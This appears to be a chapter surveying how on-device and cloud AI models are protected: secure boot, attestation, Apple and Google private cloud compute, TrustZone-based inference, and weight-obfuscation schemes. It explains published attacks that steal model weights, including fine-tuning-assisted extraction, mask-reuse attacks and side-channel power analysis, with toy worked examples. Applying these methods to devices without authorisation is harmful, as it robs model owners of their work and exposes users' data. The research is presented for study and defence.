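Cheaper devices have had similar problems. Punto Informatico's *Vulnerabilità BootROM nei chip Qualcomm* reports a Boot ROM flaw in several Qualcomm chips, including a modem used in industrial and connected devices. Qualcomm can fix the flaw only in future chips. Exploiting it also requires physical access, which a repair shop or customs officer may have.

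PCs keep more of their startup code in rewritable memory, so manufacturers can repair it. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that AI models at Google and Anthropic independently found a critical flaw in UEFI, the startup software of most PCs, that can let attackers bypass secure boot. Manufacturers are still releasing updates. Permanent code can't be repaired this way, so chip designers have good reason to keep it as small as possible. Even if the code is flawless, an attacker with the right equipment can sometimes make a chip skip a check.

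### Keeping old versions out

An update removes a flaw only if the device also refuses the older version, which still has a valid signature. *Experts find attackers can exploit decades-old UEFI flaws* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers found almost a dozen old, flawed versions of shim, a small program that PCs use to start Linux. An attacker could use one of these to get past secure boot without finding a new flaw. The remedy was to revoke them by adding them to a list of programs that PCs refuse to run. Revocation works only after someone has noticed the flawed program.

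Many phones and microcontrollers use a counter instead. The chip contains fuses, tiny links that it can blow but never restore, and each signed program includes a security version number. A device that has blown three fuses refuses any program with a number below 3. After it installs version 4, it blows a fourth fuse, and version 3 no longer runs.

With 32 fuses, the maker can raise the number only 32 times, so it normally reserves them for security fixes. The device also can't go back if version 4 turns out to be faulty. To reduce that risk, it can wait to blow the fuse until the new version has started successfully.

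A model that the maker updates separately needs its own counter. Otherwise, an attacker who knows a sound that fools last year's wake-word network could reinstall that network and play the sound.

To install an operating system, an Apple phone must get a signature from Apple online that covers the chosen version, the chip's unique number and a fresh random value. Apple stops signing old versions, and a signature saved from an earlier installation doesn't match the new random value. This check needs a connection to the maker, which many cheap devices don't have when they install software.

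### The device's own key

The device also needs its own secret key to decrypt the model and prove its identity. Ordinary flash memory is a poor place for this key because an attacker can often read it.

Many chips store the key in fuses. The factory blows a random pattern, and the fuses connect directly to the chip's encryption circuit, so software can use the key without reading it. An attacker who opens the chip may still be able to see which fuses have blown with a microscope.

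Another option is a secure element, a separate chip that resists physical attack and does its own signing and decryption. It raises the price of the device. It is also far too slow to run a neural network, so the main processor still has to handle the decrypted model.

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, avoids storing the key. One common type uses the chip's working memory, where each cell has two nearly identical halves. Tiny manufacturing differences usually decide whether a cell starts as a 0 or a 1 when the power comes on. The resulting pattern differs between chips of the same design, and even the manufacturer can't copy it into another chip.

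A few cells change their minds from one start to the next, so the chip has to correct errors. Suppose five cells start as 10110 and the factory wants them to represent a key bit of 1:

1. The chip writes the key bit five times, as 11111, and compares it with the pattern. It records a 1 wherever they differ, which gives 01001.
2. It stores 01001, called helper data, in ordinary flash memory.
3. At a later start, one cell flips and the pattern is 10010. The chip flips the positions that the helper data marks and gets 11011. The majority are 1s, so the key bit is 1.

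Someone who reads the helper data learns that the pattern was either 10110 or its opposite, 01001. If these are equally likely, the key bit remains secret. The chip repeats this for every bit of the key, which then exists only while the power is on.

### Encrypting the model

The maker normally encrypts the model once with a model key, then encrypts that key separately for each device. For Jakuš and Džapo's 28-kilobyte network, a million devices could share one encrypted model, and each would need only its own encrypted copy of the key, typically 16 or 32 bytes.

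Encryption alone doesn't stop tampering. Many ciphers combine each bit of the data with one bit of a keystream, so changing a bit of the ciphertext changes the same bit after decryption. The weight 0.1 in the earlier quantisation example is stored as 25, or 00011001 in binary. Without knowing the key, an attacker can flip the first bit of the ciphertext and change the stored weight to −103, which stands for about −0.41. The device therefore also has to check a signature.

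Vakulenko warns that keys can leak at the factory, where controlling access is difficult and expensive. One solution is to have the chip manufacturer install an initial key before the chips reach the factory. The device's maker can then use it to deliver the model key securely, even after the customer has connected the device. The maker also has to lock the debug port, a connection for engineers that gives full access to memory.

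Giving each device its own key lets the maker stop sending updates to a device whose key has leaked. It doesn't make the weights much harder to steal, though, because every device decrypts the same model and an attacker has to break into only one.

The cheapest microcontrollers lack much of this hardware. Raspberry Pi's RP2040, a one-dollar chip from 2021, has no secure boot and no fuses for keys. It runs its program from a separate flash chip, so anyone with a cheap reader can copy or replace a model stored there. Its successor, the RP2350, added signature checks and fuses in 2024 at a similar price, but an update can't add them to devices with the older chip.

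### Attestation

Secure boot protects the device, but a company at the other end of a network connection can't see whether the checks took place. Attestation gives the company evidence. Suppose a speaker's maker wants to send a new model key only to genuine speakers running the latest software:

1. As the speaker starts, each program hashes the next one before running it. The chip combines each hash, called a measurement, with the value already in a protected register.
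2. The maker's server sends the speaker a random number.
3. The speaker's protected hardware signs the register's value together with the random number, using the speaker's private key.
4. The server checks the signature with the speaker's public key, which the maker recorded at the factory. It then compares the register's value with the value that the latest software should produce. If they match, it sends the model key.

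Software can add measurements to the register but can't reset it. In a toy version, the register starts at 0, and the chip multiplies the old value by 10, adds the new measurement and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Measurements of 4, 7 and 2 give 4, then 47, then 84. If an attacker alters the second program and its measurement becomes 8, the register ends at 94. The altered program can't hide the change, because the chip recorded its measurement before it ran. A real chip combines the values with a secure hash, so the attacker can't find later measurements that bring the register back to the expected value.

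The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an answer recorded before the speaker was compromised. Apple says the attestations for its own devices contain a similar freshness code, along with chip identifiers and hashes of the startup software. However, an attacker who extracts a device's private key can sign any measurement.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Attestation also lets a phone check a server that runs a model too large for FHE. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a security review commissioned by Google, concludes that any practical AI service will have to process unencrypted data for the foreseeable future. With attestation, the phone can at least check which software will decrypt the data.

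Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service, announced in 2024, for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It originally ran only on servers with Apple's own chips, which have the same secure boot and Secure Enclave as its phones. A request takes the following steps:

1. The phone obtains one-time tokens, which show that it may use the service without identifying its owner.
2. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work across servers, offers the phone a small group of them. The phone checks that Apple has certified each server's key and that its software measurements match a release in a public log.
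3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed these checks can decrypt it.
4. As in Apple's photo search, the request passes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address from Apple.
5. A server decrypts the request, computes the answer, sends it back encrypted and deletes the data.

The tokens rely on blind signatures, which use the same multiplication property that makes RSA partially homomorphic. In the toy version, the phone needs to get a signature on 4 without showing Apple the 4. It picks a random number, 2, and sends Apple 4 × 2³ = 32. Apple raises 32 to the 7th power, which gives 32 again modulo 33. The phone divides by 2 and gets 16, the same signature on 4 as before. When the phone later spends the token, Apple sees 4 and 16, which it can't connect to the 32 it signed.

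The log makes it hard for Apple to run special software in secret. Apple can add releases to it but can't remove any without detection, and phones won't use servers whose measurements aren't in it. Apple also promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it. If an attacker physically compromises one server, the relay and the small groups of servers prevent the attacker from steering a particular person's requests to it.

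In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, independent researchers Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) examined the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it follows the published protocol, with some deviations in how it uses tokens. The service accepted some one-time tokens between two and five times. It also accepted tokens taken from a different Mac, although Apple's documentation describes a check that should prevent this. These gaps weaken Apple's usage limits more than they threaten privacy.

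Users may care more that the device sent even simple tasks, such as summarising a text, to the cloud without telling them or offering a setting to keep everything local.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for larger Gemini models. It also uses anonymous tokens, relays run by other companies and servers that attest their software. The main difference is that the phone relies on Google to compare the measurements. Anderson and colleagues explain that the phone encrypts its data to a public key it already knows. Google's key store lets a server use the matching private key only with a token from Borg Prime, Google's central system for managing servers, which issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

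Google publishes hashes of its server programs in a ledger. As of November 2025, it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so. A review of the system took 100 person-days and didn't cover the AMD-based isolation platform or the phone apps. The reviewers found that timing differences in the relay might identify users under particular conditions, but rated this hard to exploit. They concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data.

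Meta's Private Processing is a comparable service, and *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) groups it with Apple's and Google's. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source version that runs on commercially available Intel and Nvidia hardware, so smaller companies could build something similar.

### Whom the user still trusts

Anderson and colleagues consider it unavoidable that Google has this power, because whoever builds the hardware could add a hidden way to extract data. The same reasoning applies to Apple, which designs the chips, certifies the servers and writes the phone software that checks them. Apple says an outside auditor has examined its controls over how it sets up the servers. The public log protects Apple's users somewhat better than Google's, since Apple would have to either log any special server software or change the software on phones to accept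 it without a log entry.

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises that hardware from at least two independent vendors will attest to the software on any component that could leak user data. Requiring two vendors makes a false attestation harder to produce, but Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, point out that it also adds companies whose chips and firmware users must trust.

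Genuine software can have flaws too. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a flaw in the program that sets up Apple's servers. The flaw undermined the service's privacy guarantees, and its finder received a $150,000 reward. Apple had published the flawed program, so the log helped an outsider find the problem but didn't prevent it.

Attestation also identifies a program without showing what the program does. Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this with two photo-processing programs on their own test system. Both passed the same attestation and log checks, and their output pictures matched for all 27 test photographs, but one secretly kept a gradient, the information a network would use to learn from the photo.

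The gradient was enough to reconstruct the 64-by-64-pixel version of the photo that the program had fed to a network. For a unit that computes w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the gradient for each weight is that weight's input times a shared factor, and the gradient for b is the factor itself. If the gradient for a weight is 0.4 and the gradient for b is 0.5, the input was 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. No pixel value in the reconstruction was off by more than 0.00000006.

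The experiment doesn't show that Apple keeps such data, and the researchers put both programs in their log themselves. On Apple's service, a program like this would have its own log entry, and anyone could examine its published code, though mostly in compiled form because Apple releases only part of the source code. Dittmar and colleagues note that outsiders can't rebuild the programs to confirm that the source matches.

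## Running a model inside a protected part of the processor

Secure boot doesn't stop an attacker who takes over the operating system after startup. Even if the model file is encrypted, such an attacker can read the weights from memory once the device has decrypted them.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of 46,753 Android apps, found that 41% of those with on-device machine learning left their model files unprotected. Many others protected them weakly, for example by using the same encrypted model in several apps, and a simple analysis recovered even encrypted models. DeMistify's success against most of the popular apps it targeted suggests that protection has not improved much since.

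The operating system's kernel normally keeps one app from reading another's memory, so whoever controls the kernel can read every app's memory. Android's kernel, Linux, has about 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities, according to Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *FlexServe*. A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps the decrypted model in memory that the kernel can't read.

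### Arm TrustZone

Most phones use processors based on Arm's designs, which include a TEE called TrustZone. It divides the system into two worlds. The normal world runs Android or another ordinary operating system with its apps. The secure world runs a much smaller operating system and a few trusted programs, such as one that manages keys. When an app needs a trusted program, the processor switches worlds:

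1. The app asks the kernel, which executes a special instruction, the secure monitor call.
2. This starts the monitor, a small program with the highest privileges on the chip. It saves the state of the normal world and loads that of the secure world.
3. The trusted program does its work in protected memory and puts the answer in memory that both worlds can read.
4. Another monitor call switches back.

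A memory controller enforces the separation in hardware. It holds a list of eight protected regions, each an unbroken stretch of physical memory. The controller blocks any attempt by the normal world to read these regions, even if the request comes from the kernel. The secure world can read both protected and unprotected memory.

TrustZone also controls access to peripherals, such as cameras and accelerators. The processor operates these by reading and writing special addresses, and TrustZone can block the normal world from using those addresses. Many peripherals can also read and write memory without going through the processor, so the memory controller checks their requests too. Otherwise, an attacker could use a peripheral to copy the model out of protected memory.

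A smart speaker could assign its microphone to the secure world and run its wake-word network there. An intruder in the ordinary operating system would then get no sound from the microphone before the wake word. In practice, manufacturers usually design devices to fix the division between the secure and normal worlds at startup. They reserve a small amount of secure memory, enough for keys, and leave the accelerator in the normal world.

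### Inside the TEE or outside it

A very small network can run entirely inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). Jakuš and Džapo's wake-word network, for example, processed audio in real time without the accelerator, though it used more energy that way.

Larger networks are much slower without an accelerator. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested image classifiers on a desktop computer with SGX, Intel's TEE. ResNet18 processed 7.7 images per second inside the TEE and 289 on an unprotected GPU. For VGG16, a larger network, the figures were 1.6 and 103. Zhang and colleagues considered 30 images per second the minimum for real-time use.

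Language models also need far more memory than manufacturers usually reserve. Llama-3-8B takes up about 8 gigabytes with 8-bit weights. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran it on a small Arm computer, where the processor took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. The accelerator made this stage 12.5 times faster.

Most of the computation in running a neural network is weighted sums. Activation functions and other non-linear steps account for only about 1.5% of the computation in the networks Zhang and colleagues discuss. Many designs therefore keep the non-linear steps in the TEE and send the weighted sums to the accelerator, but anyone who controls the normal world can read whatever the accelerator receives.

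### Three ways to split a network

Slalom, an early design, hides the data from the GPU with random masks. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and 1 and inputs 2 and 3, and arithmetic is modulo 100. The TEE adds the masks 45 and 60 to the inputs and sends 47 and 63 to the GPU, which computes 2 × 47 + 1 × 63 = 157, or 57. The TEE computed the same weighted sum for the masks in advance, 2 × 45 + 1 × 60 = 150, or 50. It subtracts 50 from 57 to get 7, the correct answer. The TEE can also check the GPU's work with the same kind of random test that zero-knowledge proofs use for matrix products.

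Slalom hides the inputs from the GPU but gives it the unencrypted weights, so it does nothing to stop model theft. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Slalom takes 14 times as long as unprotected inference on ResNet18.

DarkneTZ keeps the last layers of the network in TrustZone and runs the rest outside, unprotected. The main purpose is to protect the training data, since the last layers can reveal a lot about which examples the network learned from.

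ShadowNet keeps the non-linear steps in the TEE and disguises the weights it sends to the GPU. In simplified form, it multiplies each unit's weights by a secret number and shuffles the units. Suppose unit A has weights (2, 1) and unit B has (1, 3). The TEE multiplies A by 5 and B by 3, swaps them and sends (3, 9) and (10, 5) to the GPU. For the inputs 2 and 3, the GPU returns 33 and 35. The TEE divides by the secret numbers and swaps the results back to get 7 for A and 11 for B. ShadowNet also masks the inputs.

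### Stealing a private model with a public one

Few companies train a network from scratch. Most start with a public one and adjust it on their own data, a process called fine-tuning, which usually changes each weight only a little. Zhang and colleagues used this to attack split networks:

1. The attacker identifies a public network with the same architecture.
2. The attacker copies the exposed weights into it. Where the TEE hides a layer, the public weights stay in place.
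3. The attacker sends the protected model a few inputs, fewer than 1% as many as the owner trained it on, and trains the copy on the answers.

In the ShadowNet example, the public network's units might have weights (2.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 2.8). Multiplying by 5 doesn't change the ratio between a unit's weights, so (10, 5) clearly matches (2.1, 0.9), and (3, 9) matches (1.1, 2.8). The attacker can also estimate the secret multiplier, since 10/2.1 is about 4.8 and 5/0.9 is about 5.6.

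The table shows the results for a ResNet18 that sorts pictures into 100 categories.

| Design | What the TEE holds | Accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 81.6% |
| SOTER | A random 20% of the layers | 79.3% |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear steps | 78.5% |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 78.0% |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of the weights, and the ReLU steps | 74.8% |
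| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 70.1% |
| Whole model in the TEE | Everything | 15.4% |

Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, attacks on ShadowNet worked as well on average as attacks on an unprotected model, and the attackers recovered 95% of the weights ShadowNet had disguised. DarkneTZ also failed to protect the training data. For one network protected by DarkneTZ, attackers correctly judged whether a picture was in the training set 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

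The 15.4% for a fully protected model reflects the small number of queries. An attacker with more queries could train a better copy from the answers alone, and a TEE can't prevent that.

Putting more of the network in the TEE makes theft harder, but it removes most of the benefit of splitting. The designs with an adjustable split needed an average of 82% to 95% of the computation in the TEE to make theft as hard as it is with the whole model inside. The amount needed is also hard to predict. When Zhang and colleagues shielded the last layers of the classifier AlexNet, 39% was enough for two datasets, while two others needed 100%.

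### TEESlice

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the usual order of work, in which the owner fine-tunes the whole network on private data and then splits it, so every layer contains some private information. Their design, TEESlice, splits the network before training. It leaves the weights of a public network unchanged and adds small layers, called slices, that take the output of one public layer and feed into a later one. Training on the private data changes only the slices, so only they need to stay secret.

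Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the layer it feeds into. Training starts with many slices, then repeatedly removes the least important ones as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original network's. The trusted execution environment (TEE) runs the remaining slices and the non-linear steps, and the GPU runs the public layers on masked data.

On average, 5% of the computation stayed in the TEE. A stolen copy of the ResNet18 model in the table reached 10.9% accuracy, about the same as when the whole network ran in the TEE. TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images per second, compared with 1.6 to 7.7 for whole networks in the TEE and 103 to 495 without protection. The GPU accounted for 3% of the running time, and the rest went on the slices, the non-linear steps and moving data in and out of the TEE.

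TEESlice works only if the owner is willing to retrain the model and can start from a public one. A company that trained its own network from scratch has no public layers to run outside the protected part of the processor.

### The problem of reused masks

TEESlice and Slalom need new masks for every inference. To remove a mask, the TEE needs the weighted sums for that mask, and computing them takes as much work as the original layer. A device can prepare masks while idle. Some designs save time and memory by storing a few masks and combining them in random amounts.

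Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that hiding data with random combinations of a few stored masks is unsafe. Suppose the device stores a single mask, (1, 2), and adds a random multiple of it each time. With a multiple of 40, the data (5, 3) becomes (45, 83). The attacker doubles the first number and subtracts the second, which gives 90 − 83 = 7. The original data gives the same result, 2 × 5 − 3 = 7, and so would any other multiple of the mask. With ten stored masks and thousands of numbers, the attacker can find thousands of combinations that the masks don't affect.

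The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama-3-8B in about six minutes when used against TransLinkGuard, a design that shuffles the weights and uses masks to hide the shuffling. The attack also defeats the checks that SOTER uses to detect a GPU that returns false results. SOTER mixes test inputs with known answers into the real data, but it builds all the test inputs from ten stored ones, so an attacker can recognise them, process them correctly and tamper with everything else.

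### Better disguises and how they failed

Later designs also tried to hide the ratios between a unit's weights. ArrowCloak, from 2025, adds a different multiple of one secret list to each unit's weights. If the secret list is (4, −3), unit A's disguised weights (10, 5) might become (10, 5) + 2 × (4, −3) = (18, −1), which is no longer a multiple of (2, 1). The TEE can undo this with little computation, because it needs to compute the weighted sum for the secret list only once per layer.

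The weakness is that every unit contains the same list. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used a standard matrix method to find what the disguised weights had in common and remove it. They could then match at least 99.92% of the disguised lists to a public model. Without querying the protected models, they rebuilt classifiers that gave the same answers as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of inputs.

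ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as learning with errors (LWE), the hard problem that homomorphic encryption relies on. Liu and colleagues found that the argument was backwards. The designers had rewritten weight recovery to look like LWE, which doesn't make it hard. They needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE.

Adding more secret lists helps somewhat. With 512 lists instead of 64, a rebuilt text classifier agreed with the original 48.1% of the time, down from 95.5%. The task had only two possible answers, so 48.1% is no better than guessing. However, the attackers could still match 99.98% of the disguised lists, and the extra lists require the TEE to store and compute more.

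In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues explained why so many of these schemes fail in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. All seven schemes they examined use some combination of four operations: changing a few weights, adding a few secret lists, shuffling and scaling. None of the four hides the ratios well.

Some schemes change the disguise regularly to stop attackers building up information about it. This can backfire, because each change gives the attacker another view of the same weights, and Zhou and colleagues needed only four views to separate the secret lists from the weights. They proposed two further operations that mix the weights of different units. With these, stolen copies were about as accurate as those an attacker could make from queries alone, but the researchers tested the operations only against their own attack and don't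 claim they are secure in general.

Using a separate random number to hide each weight would protect the weights well, but removing the effect of those numbers would take the TEE as long as running the layer. Designers therefore hide the weights using transformations with a simple structure, which attackers try to discover.

Amulet, by Mao and colleagues, disguises the whole network once and then runs it entirely on the GPU. It multiplies each weight matrix on both sides by random matrices, which mixes its rows and columns, and rewrites the non-linear steps to work on disguised data. The TEE only disguises the input and restores the output. Inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as it did without protection, but was 8 to 9 times faster than running the whole network in the TEE.

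Amulet is presented with a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. Neither of the attacks above targets Amulet, but its disguise stays the same between requests, so an attacker can watch any number of inputs pass through it. Given what happened to ArrowCloak, outside cryptographers should check the proof before anyone relies on it.

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) splits the weights of image networks into pieces. For example, the weights (5, 3) equal 0.5 × (4, 2) + (3, 2). The GPU computes with (4, 2), (3, 2) and some decoys, and only the TEE holds the multiplier, 0.5, and the record of which results to combine. The setup procedure generates one input mask and stores its effect on each layer, which would be unsafe if the device reused that mask. The abstract reports 16% less overhead than comparable schemes, but it still contains a note to replace the figure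 with the real value, so the speed claim is unreliable.

### A whole language model in TrustZone

TZ-LLM keeps all the weights in the secure world and gives the secure world access to the accelerator, so it doesn't need to disguise them. The first obstacle is memory, because permanently reserving 8 gigabytes for Llama-3-8B would leave too little for other apps on most phones. TZ-LLM therefore allocates the memory when a request arrives and releases it later.

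Borrowing memory is slow because each of TrustZone's protected regions has to be one continuous block. The operating system must first move any data in the way, which can take 4.2 seconds for 8 gigabytes. The device also has to start the inference program, load the encrypted weights from flash storage and decrypt them. Together, these steps add 11.6 seconds before the model starts processing the prompt.

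TZ-LLM avoids much of this delay by preparing the next layer's weights while the accelerator computes the current layer. A language model uses its weights in a fixed order, so the rest of the system can allocate memory for them, load them and decrypt them before they are needed. If preparing and computing a layer each took one second, four layers would take eight seconds without overlap and five seconds with it.

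The processor divides its time between preparing weights and doing the parts of the computation that don't suit the accelerator. TZ-LLM gives computation priority and splits the preparation into small pieces so that computation can interrupt it. After answering a request, it releases the weights of the last layers first and keeps those of the earliest layers for as long as memory allows. This lets the next request start immediately and keeps the protected region contiguous.

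### A driver of 1,000 lines

The accelerator also needs a driver, the software that operates it. The Linux driver for this chip and the parts of Linux it depends on total about 60,000 lines of code. Moving all that code into the secure world would be risky because everything there that handles the weights is part of the trusted computing base, where a single flaw could expose them. Restarting a full driver at each switch between worlds would also take 32 milliseconds.

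Wang and colleagues left most of the driver in Linux and wrote a secure one of about 1,000 lines that only runs jobs:

1. The secure world prepares a job in protected memory and adds an empty placeholder to the Linux driver's queue.
2. When the placeholder reaches the front, the Linux driver hands over the accelerator.
3. The secure driver blocks the normal world from controlling the accelerator and waits for any earlier job to finish. Only then does it let the accelerator read protected memory.
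4. It runs the job and returns the accelerator to Linux.

The order within step 3 matters because a job that the normal world had already started could copy the weights out if the accelerator got access sooner. A compromised Linux driver could also repeat jobs or run them in the wrong order, so the secure driver numbers each job and checks the number before running it.

The 1,000 lines are only a small part of the trusted computing base, which also includes the secure operating system (about 17,000 lines), the monitor, and llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. The secure operating system lets the new driver control only the accelerator, to limit the damage from a flaw in the driver.

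Wang and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights on a board with 16 gigabytes of memory. The table compares TZ-LLM with three other ways of running them.

| Compared with | Time to the first token | Speed of writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain TrustZone version, without the accelerator | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| Unprotected, loading weights from flash | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
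| Unprotected, weights already in memory | 2.5–3.7 times as long for short chats, 8.1–21.2% longer for other tasks | 1.3–4.9% slower |

The 5.2% to 28.3% slowdown applies only if the unprotected model would also have to load its weights for each request. A phone that keeps its model in memory would lose much more time on short prompts, though keeping some of the weights in secure memory reduces the delay.

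### Protecting memory page by page

FlexServe, a system by Wu and colleagues, removes the need for a single unbroken block of memory. It uses hardware that Arm added for running virtual machines. Every address that the ordinary operating system uses passes through an extra table, which a small monitor controls. To protect a page of memory, usually 4 kilobytes, the monitor deletes that page's entry from the table. Because the pages can be anywhere in memory, allocating 8 gigabytes took 0.57 seconds instead of 6.44.

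Wang and colleagues had rejected this approach because the extra table slows down ordinary apps while it is on. They measured an average slowdown of 2.0% and a maximum of 9.8%. FlexServe switches the table off when nobody is using the model. Before switching it on again, code in the secure world takes about 3 milliseconds to check that nobody has altered the monitor.

FlexServe produced its first token 2.44 times sooner on average than a TrustZone version that, like TZ-LLM, overlaps the loading steps and uses the accelerator. Nobody has compared FlexServe with TZ-LLM itself. FlexServe's monitor adds about 4,500 lines of code to the trusted computing base.

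### What TrustZone leaves exposed

TZ-LLM's threat model assumes that the attacker wants to steal the weights and controls the ordinary operating system, its apps and even other trusted programs. It excludes side channels, attacks on the cryptography, attacks that only stop the model from working, and physical attacks on memory. TrustZone blocks requests for the weights from the ordinary operating system and its apps but doesn't encrypt the memory chips, so anyone who can read the chips directly can get the weights.

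The ordinary operating system can also see how much memory each block of weights takes and how long each accelerator job runs. Wang and colleagues say this may reveal the model's structure but not the weights.

Users get less protection than the model's owner. An ordinary chat app runs in the normal world, so a compromised operating system can read the prompt before it enters the secure world and the answer after it leaves. FlexServe also can't protect the prompt and answer unless the program that sends the prompt runs in the secure world, and manufacturers decide which programs may run there.

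### Newer phones and smaller chips

Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture adds protected virtual machines, called realms, that the ordinary operating system can manage but not read. The hardware tracks which world each page of memory belongs to, so a realm's memory doesn't have to be one continuous block. The design also supports memory encryption, which Wang and colleagues describe as the future defense against physical attacks on memory. They note that phones don't yet have such hardware.

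Android's protected virtual machines offer something similar on existing chips. ASGARD runs neural networks in one of these machines and gives it direct access to the accelerator. But according to Wu and colleagues, each virtual machine needs its own operating system, which takes up memory and slows the device down even when the model is idle.

Arm also makes a version of TrustZone for microcontrollers, including the chip that Jakuš and Džapo used. It has two worlds but no monitor program. The address of a piece of code determines which world it belongs to, and a normal program can enter the secure world only by calling a function at an approved entry point. The hardware makes the switch in a few clock cycles, so a device can switch often with little delay.

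A survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite found that masking, obfuscation and even TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, require too much computation for machine learning on microcontrollers. It considered secure boot and blocking outside access to the chip's memory practical. Running a wake-word network in the secure world adds little computation, so it is probably a better choice on these chips than disguising the weights.

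## Physical attacks on the chip and the defences against them

A chip emits radio waves while it uses the weights, even if they are kept in protected memory. TrustZone doesn't defend against physical attacks, so a person who has the device can measure those emissions or disturb the chip until it makes a mistake. Since the 1990s, researchers have used both methods to extract encryption keys from smart cards and similar devices, and they now apply them to neural networks.

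### Why emissions depend on the numbers

A chip stores each number as a row of bits. Switching a bit between 0 and 1 moves a little electric charge, which draws current and sends out a faint radio pulse. The more bits change at once, the stronger the pulse. Replacing 3 (0011) with 4 (0100) changes three bits, while replacing 4 with 5 (0101) changes only one. Engineers call the number of changed bits the Hamming distance.

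An accelerator computes a unit's weighted sum in steps, adding one or a few products at a time to a running total and writing each new total over the old one. The number of bits that change, and therefore the strength of the pulse, depends on the weight the chip has just used.

### Confirming a guess about one weight

Suppose a unit's first weight is 3, and an attacker who doesn't know this feeds in the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7. The running total starts at zero, so the number of bits that change equals the number of 1s in the binary product. The attacker can calculate this number for any guessed weight and compare it with the measurements.

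| Input | Measured strength | Predicted if the weight is 3 | Predicted if the weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 2.9 | 3 | 3 |

Correlation measures how closely two lists rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation with the measurements is 0.97 for the guess of 3 and −0.21 for the guess of 5. A guess of 6 would fit exactly as well as 3, because doubling a binary number adds a 0 at the end. Later weights usually avoid this problem because the total no longer starts at zero.

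Real measurements are much noisier because thousands of other circuits switch at the same time. Averaging repeated measurements divides the random noise by the square root of the number of measurements. If the noise is 1,000 times as strong as the signal, averaging a million measurements reduces it to the signal's strength.

Once the attacker knows the first weight, they can calculate the running total and move on to the second. This makes the method practical. There are 35,330 possible 16-bit weights between −5 and 5, so guessing nine together would take about 10⁴¹ tests, while guessing them one at a time takes about 318,000.

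### BarraCUDA

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used this method on two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers with a GPU for robots, cameras and other devices. They assume that the attacker can open the device, has an identical board to study beforehand, already knows the network's layout, and can record the chip while it processes many known inputs. The attack doesn't require a flaw in the device's software.

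Measuring the older board, the Jetson Nano, took 10 days, and aligning the recordings in time took another one or two. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, each step took one day. The attacker then needed about six minutes of computing for each 16-bit weight on the older board and five minutes for each 8-bit weight on the newer one.

At those speeds, recovering 10,000 weights one after another would take 35 to 42 days, and 10 million weights would take 95 to 114 years. But the attacker has to make the measurements only once, and many computers can share the calculation. With 1,000 graphics cards, 10 million weights would also take 35 to 42 days.

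The researchers recovered only 9,564 weights and constants from two layers on the older board and 316 from one layer on the newer one. After the first layer, the newer board usually adds four products at once, so an attacker has to guess four 8-bit weights together, which gives 4.3 billion combinations instead of the 256 for a single weight. The researchers thought that stealing a whole network was beyond their computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

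Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow guidelines to prevent physical access and information leakage. That advice helps a factory that keeps its robots behind a locked door, but not a company that sells cameras to the public, because the buyer may be the attacker.

### Deeper layers are harder

The estimate for 10 million weights assumes, as the *BarraCUDA* researchers expected, that weights deep in the network are as easy to recover as those near the start. Three of those researchers later worked on *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which found the opposite.

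The new study simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. Extracting an AES key took fewer than 10 measurements. Making a working copy of an eight-layer image classifier took 5,000, and copying one with 11 layers took 20,000. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 measurements weren't enough, and the computing had already cost more than $5,000.

One reason is that the numbers vary less in deeper layers, partly because ReLU turns many of them into zeros. If an input to a unit is always zero, the weight on that input never affects the running total, so the emissions carry no information about it.

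Rounding also hides small differences between weights. Suppose a chip keeps three digits of each number and the running total is 812. With an input of 0.1, a weight of 3.1 adds 0.31 and a weight of 4.2 adds 0.42, but the chip stores 812 either way. In 16-bit arithmetic, two neighbouring guesses for a unit's second weight gave the same total about half the time, and neighbouring guesses for the last weights in long sums almost always did.

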